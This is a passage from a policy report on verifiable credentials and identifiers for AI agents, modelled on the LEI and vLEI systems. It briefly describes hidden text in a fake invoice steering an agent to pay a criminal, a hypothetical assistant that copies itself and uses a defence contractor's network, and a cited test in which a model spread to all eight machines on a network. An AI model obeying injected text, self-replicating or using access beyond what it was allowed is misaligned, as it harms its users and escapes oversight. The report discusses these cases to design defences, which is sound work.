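GLEIF estimates that a computer can verify a chain of four credentials in about a millisecond if recent data is already saved, but needs several seconds if it has to fetch everything afresh. The paper applies these estimates to 28 million consumer transactions a day, a rough figure for the American purchases that agents might handle. The checks would take one server about eight hours at one millisecond each, but would keep about 1,600 servers busy all day at five seconds each. The paper's estimate for real systems is between these, at tens to low hundreds of servers,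 though it notes that nobody has yet measured this properly.

It concludes that checks on this scale are practical only with saved data, which limits how fresh the revocation information can be. That conflicts with Hood's rule that saved results are never sufficient for a vLEI. Hood's rule makes sense for a large currency transfer, where certainty is worth a wait of a few seconds, but a grocery purchase could reasonably rely on data that is a few minutes old.

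Very small payments between agents are the most difficult case. One million agents each making 10,000 payments a day would produce about 350 times as many transactions as the consumer example. The working paper estimates that each check could cost as much as the payment. That volume is speculative, but agents already make small payments through x402, a protocol for paying per request online. On one blockchain, these payments averaged about $0.39 in May 2026.

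### Sub-agents and hijacked agents

The exporter's treasury agent might ask a second agent to find the best exchange rate and a third to make the transfer. GLEIF hasn't decided whether the first agent could pass on part of its mandate or whether a person would have to issue a new one to each agent. Passing it on could spread authority further than the finance chief intended, while issuing new mandates could be slow when agents exist for only a few minutes. The supplier-payment pilot avoids the problem by excluding chains of agents. Hood's draft allows them, and the recipient traces a request back through each agent that passed it on to the person who authorised the first agent.

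Even a single agent's limits can be hard to write down. A cap of $500,000 is easy for software to check, but an instruction to pay only for "reasonable" travel is not. South and colleagues note that the scope of agents' authority is difficult to define because agents are flexible and can take many different actions.

There is also no way yet to prove that the agent using a mandate is still the one the finance chief approved. The credential shows that someone controls the right key, but not that the agent is running the same model with the same instructions, which GLEIF lists as an open problem. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no current credential system can detect whether an attacker has manipulated an agent's reasoning. For example, hidden text in a fake invoice might cause the agent to pay a criminal, and the payment would still arrive with a valid chain of credentials.

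Terminal 3 keeps the keys away from the AI model. The model proposes a payment, and separate software on secure hardware checks it against the rules before signing. This protects the keys and blocks payments that break the rules, but a manipulated model could still propose a harmful payment that the rules allow. Tight limits on amounts and recipients would cap the loss. An agent can also make mistakes without being manipulated. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a separate record of how reliable an agent is, because an identity credential covers only who is acting and with what authority.

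## Would identifiers for the agents themselves work as the LEI does?

Identifiers for AI agents would work only partly like the LEI. The LEI's history is a good guide to getting people to register, but a poor one to counting agents or protecting the privacy of the people who run them. A company is a single legal entity that usually lasts for years, whereas anyone can copy an AI agent in seconds, run a thousand copies and delete them all the same afternoon.

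There is still a good reason to give agents identifiers. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) imagine an agent that malfunctions and disrupts many websites at once. Each website can block the agent, but it can move on to others. If it showed the same identifier everywhere, the company running it could see that the websites' complaints all concerned one agent and shut it down.

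### What the proposals copy

Chan, Kolt and colleagues would give an ID to each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one user's chat session. The ID would contain a unique identifier and information such as safety test results or past incidents. Their precedents include aircraft tail numbers, which link an aircraft to its maintenance history, and HTTPS certificates, which browsers use to confirm that a website is genuine. A follow-up paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), adds identity binding, which means checking the identity of a person or organisation and linking it to an agent. It compares this to car licence plates and refers briefly to business registration numbers, but neither paper mentions the LEI.

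*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) draws on precedents closer to the LEI, namely company registration, securities identifiers and business numbering systems. It proposes three tiers of registration, which *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail. Basic registration gives the agent a number. Standard registration also records its function, its operator, the data it may use and its degree of autonomy, and brings some legal protection. For full registration, the operator also posts a bond and accepts a procedure for resolving disputes.

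Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design, from a workshop that August, in which agents would carry pseudonyms that a registry could trace to a responsible person or organisation. Like Chan, Wei and colleagues, they use the licence plate as their model.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, use the corporation as their model instead. They separate "thin" identity, which ties an agent's actions to a human, from "thick" identity, which distinguishes one agent from another. A registry could link agents' actions to humans without being able to tell the agents apart.

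Drake's draft for the IETF, *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), copies the internet's domain name system, in which ICANN sets policy, Verisign runs the .com registry and firms such as GoDaddy sell names to the public. The LEI system divides responsibility similarly among the Regulatory Oversight Committee, GLEIF and the issuers, so Drake arrives at much the same structure from a different precedent. The draft is a work in progress, and according to the IETF (2026), the April version was due to expire on 16 October.

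| Feature | LEI | Proposed identifiers for agents |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | A legal entity | A chat session, or a company run by AI |
| Number and lifespan | About 3 million, with yearly renewal | Possibly billions, some lasting milliseconds |
| Who checks the entry | Accredited issuers | The agent's provider, an independent registry or a government |
| Who sees the record | Everyone | Depends on the design, with names often hidden |
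| Who pays | Usually the holder | Mostly undecided |
| Who can require it | National regulators | Regulators, banks and online platforms |
| Those who stay out | Cannot make certain trades | Face limits on services or lose access |

### What counts as one agent?

Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem with a household that asks its AI assistant to speed up the internet connection. The assistant, a version of Claude, makes 17 copies of itself, which consult agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives because one of the agents has been using a defence contractor's network. The agent that approved the change identified itself as a version of Claude that nobody recognises, and some of the other agents no longer exist. The original assistant and its 17 copies could count as one agent or as 18.

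An LEI issuer rarely faces this question, because company law has already settled what counts as one company. A registry of agents would need its own rules, and Chan and colleagues' 2024 paper suggests some:

- A saved session keeps its ID when the user reopens it.
- If a session splits into two branches, each branch gets a new ID with a link to the original.
- If two instances combine, the result gets a new ID with links to both, since the originals may still be running.
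- If someone trains the underlying system further, the part of the ID that refers to the system changes.

When one company absorbs another, the LEI system similarly links the old record to the buyer's LEI. A registry of agents could do the same, but only where someone notices the change. Company mergers leave legal documents, but a user can paste the contents of one chat session into another, and the provider may never know that the second continues the first.

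Even a perfect family tree of agents wouldn't show which ones share a goal. This matters to Arbel and colleagues because they want the law to deter agents directly, and punishing one agent won't deter another with different aims. They propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It could act only with a secure digital certificate, and it would hold the money and computing power that its agents need.

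The agent in charge would therefore have a reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals. If it chose badly, the others might waste the company's resources or expose it to lawsuits. A-corps that kept choosing badly would run out of money, and the survivors would behave consistently enough for fines to influence them. This argument relies on agents being good at judging each other's goals, which human developers still can't do reliably.

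An A-corp would probably also qualify for an ordinary LEI, since it could make contracts in its own name, though that code wouldn't tell its agents apart. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a summary by Arbel and colleagues, Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill for similar "Automated Companies" on 29 May 2026. In July, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) proposed another legal entity for agents in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*.

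### Issuing identifiers fast enough

Hadfield and colleagues want a system that can handle agents that exist for 20 milliseconds as well as those that last 20 years. Codes in the LEI format wouldn't run out, because the 12 characters specific to the entity allow 36¹² combinations, or about 4.7 billion billion, for each issuer's prefix.

Checking applicants is much slower. Even in the rush before the EU's 2018 deadline, LEI issuers assigned just over 10,000 codes on the busiest day. If operators created a million agents a day, a registry would need to work about 100 times faster. Annual renewal would also be pointless for agents that exist for only a few hours.

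The obvious approach is to check the operator carefully once, then have software issue identifiers for its agents. The non-profit Let's Encrypt set a precedent when it automated the issuing of website certificates for HTTPS. Chan and colleagues suggest a similar service for people who run their own agents. The LEI's methods would still suit checking an operator that is a company, but they would be of little use for issuing identifiers to its agents automatically.

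### Checking that the entry is true

LEI issuers rely on business registers, and agents have no equivalent. Much of what a counterparty wants to know about an agent, such as which model it uses, is known mainly to the company that supplies the agent.

Chan and colleagues' 2024 paper describes three attacks: changing an ID on its way to the recipient, forging one, and attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. Digital signatures and similar cryptographic tools can help defend against all three, but they can't show that the information in an ID is correct. That information may be out of date, for example. OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the document that described the model. LEI records also go out of date when a company changes its name, but an agent may change far more often.

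Drake's draft adds a physical check. A security chip contains a secret key that nobody can extract, so creating 1,000 fake identities would require 1,000 devices. Agents without such a chip could take part but would start with a lower trust rating. Needing so many devices makes mass fraud expensive, but the key doesn't by itself show who owns the device or what the owner has told the agent to do.

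The organizations that do the checking therefore need to be checked themselves. Chan and colleagues' 2025 paper gives the example of TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did no checking. A 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman found evidence that the websites TrustARC certified were less trustworthy than others. The domain name system is a weak model for this because ICANN leaves the details of registrants' identity to each registry, as its founding chair, Dyson, explains in *A critical and timely question*. She describes a coalition that plans to apply to run a ".agent" domain. The domain's value as an identity system would depend heavily on the checks the coalition chose to make.

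The LEI is a better precedent on this point because GLEIF accredits issuers and monitors the quality of their data. Blycha and colleagues similarly want registries to be independent of every AI operator, so that governments don't have to rely on a company's claims about its own agents. A government could run the registry or accredit someone else to run it.

### Pseudonyms instead of public records

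The public LEI database reveals little about most companies that business registers don't already show, but a public database of agents could reveal a great deal about private people. An assistant that shops, books appointments and answers messages for years would leave a detailed record of its user's life. Chan and colleagues warn that businesses could track its identifier as they track browser cookies, and that governments could force providers to name users. Less anonymity could also discourage whistleblowers, and leaked logs could help criminals choose which agents to hijack.

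Hadfield and colleagues try to avoid this by keeping names out of ordinary transactions. Suppose an agent is buying a laptop for its user. The user has already registered the agent with an independent registry, which knows who the user is. The agent shows the shop only a pseudonym. The shop can ignore the pseudonym, confirm that it exists, or ask for permission to see parts of the agent's profile, such as its spending authority. If the agent commits fraud, the shop can ask the registry to trace the person responsible. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive data and release it only through a legal process.

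This is a sensible design, but it gives up two advantages of open data. Outsiders can't challenge mistakes in records they can't see, as anyone can with an LEI record. The design also uses "pairwise" pseudonyms, which usually means that an agent shows a different pseudonym to each counterparty. Two websites would then need the registry's help to tell that the same agent had attacked them both, which would make the shutdown that Chan and colleagues imagine harder to carry out.

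The registry would also hold valuable, secret information linking each pseudonym to a person. Chan and colleagues' 2025 paper leaves open who should be able to request this information and under what conditions. The LEI offers little guidance here because it excludes private individuals. But the profile of an agent run by a company could include the company's LEI, so only private users would need pseudonyms.

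### Getting operators to register

Agent identifiers would share the LEI's economic problem, in that the operator does the work while others get much of the benefit. Charging for each agent would make this worse. At the LEI's 2019 renewal price of about $50, a bank with 10,000 agents would pay $500,000 a year. A fee for each operator would be more practical.

People register companies partly because the law then limits how much they can lose, and Werbach would offer similar protection to operators who register their agents. The registry's data would help insurers set prices, and he expects the resulting insurance market to sustain the system without government mandates. The LEI never offered its holders such a clear benefit, so its weak voluntary uptake doesn't show that this would fail. But a legislature or a court would still have to grant the protection. Limited liability can also leave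 victims unpaid, so Werbach wants bonds and would let courts hold the people behind an agent liable in some cases.

Arbel and colleagues doubt that voluntary adoption will be enough and want registration to be compulsory in fields such as finance and health care. Hadfield and colleagues think companies could start without new laws by adopting existing and proposed standards. The LEI's history supports Arbel and colleagues' view, since registrations surged when regulators made the code a condition of trading.

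HTTPS became normal without central enforcement, partly because browsers warned people about websites that didn't use it. A few powerful companies could make IDs normal for agents in a similar way. For example, a telephone company could refuse to connect an agent without an ID, or a website could limit how many requests such an agent makes. So agent IDs, like the LEI, need someone to insist on registration, but this needn't be a government.

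Existing laws don't go this far. The EU's AI Act requires providers of certain high-risk systems to register themselves and their systems, but Blycha and colleagues think this requirement probably leaves out most agents. They also describe a draft law in Vietnam that would extend electronic identity to software and link the software's identity to that of its owner or manager.

### Agents that stay out

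A broker knows when its client is a company and can ask for an LEI. But a website often can't tell whether a visitor is an agent or a person, so an agent can avoid an ID check by pretending to be human. Tests to tell people from software are unreliable, and Hadfield and colleagues note that identity systems can burden people by making them prove they aren't agents. Registration would therefore work best where businesses already identify every customer, as banks do.

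Some people would have innocent reasons for running agents without IDs. Someone who runs an agent on a home computer has no provider to issue an ID, and a strict rule could lock that person out or force them to use a large company's service. Chan and colleagues' 2024 paper therefore recommends that services limit agents without IDs instead of banning them. This is fairer to hobbyists, but it would also let criminals keep using agents without IDs, within those limits.

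Criminals could also steal identifiers. Unlike a bare LEI, an agent's ID is useful to a thief who also has its secret key. The thief's agent could then send spam or attack computers in someone else's name, and an innocent user might struggle to prove what had happened. Chan and colleagues say that investigators shouldn't treat an ID as conclusive evidence, and that anyone who can see an ID should be able to learn if it has been compromised. The vLEI's system for revoking credentials would be a useful model for this.

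Agents that copy themselves without permission are the hardest case, because they have no operator to register them. Blycha and colleagues describe an Anthropic test in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines on a network in four of five trials, though the researchers had made the machines trivially easy to break into. They argue that such an agent would still need money, data or computing power, and that registered businesses could refuse to deal with it. The agent could reach fewer resources as more businesses took part. They therefore want registration to begin before a large population of unregistered agents builds up.

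That would help, but agents using stolen credentials would get around some of these refusals. Hadfield and colleagues also warn that agents shut out of ordinary finance might turn to cryptocurrencies, where nobody checks identities.

Gaps in the LEI's coverage were tolerable because its founders mainly wanted to measure large financial exposures, and the few businesses that have codes report most derivatives by value. An agent registry might likewise cover the banks and large companies that handle most of the money. But the harm an agent can do doesn't depend on the size of its operator, so a registry that missed only a few agents could still miss the most dangerous ones.
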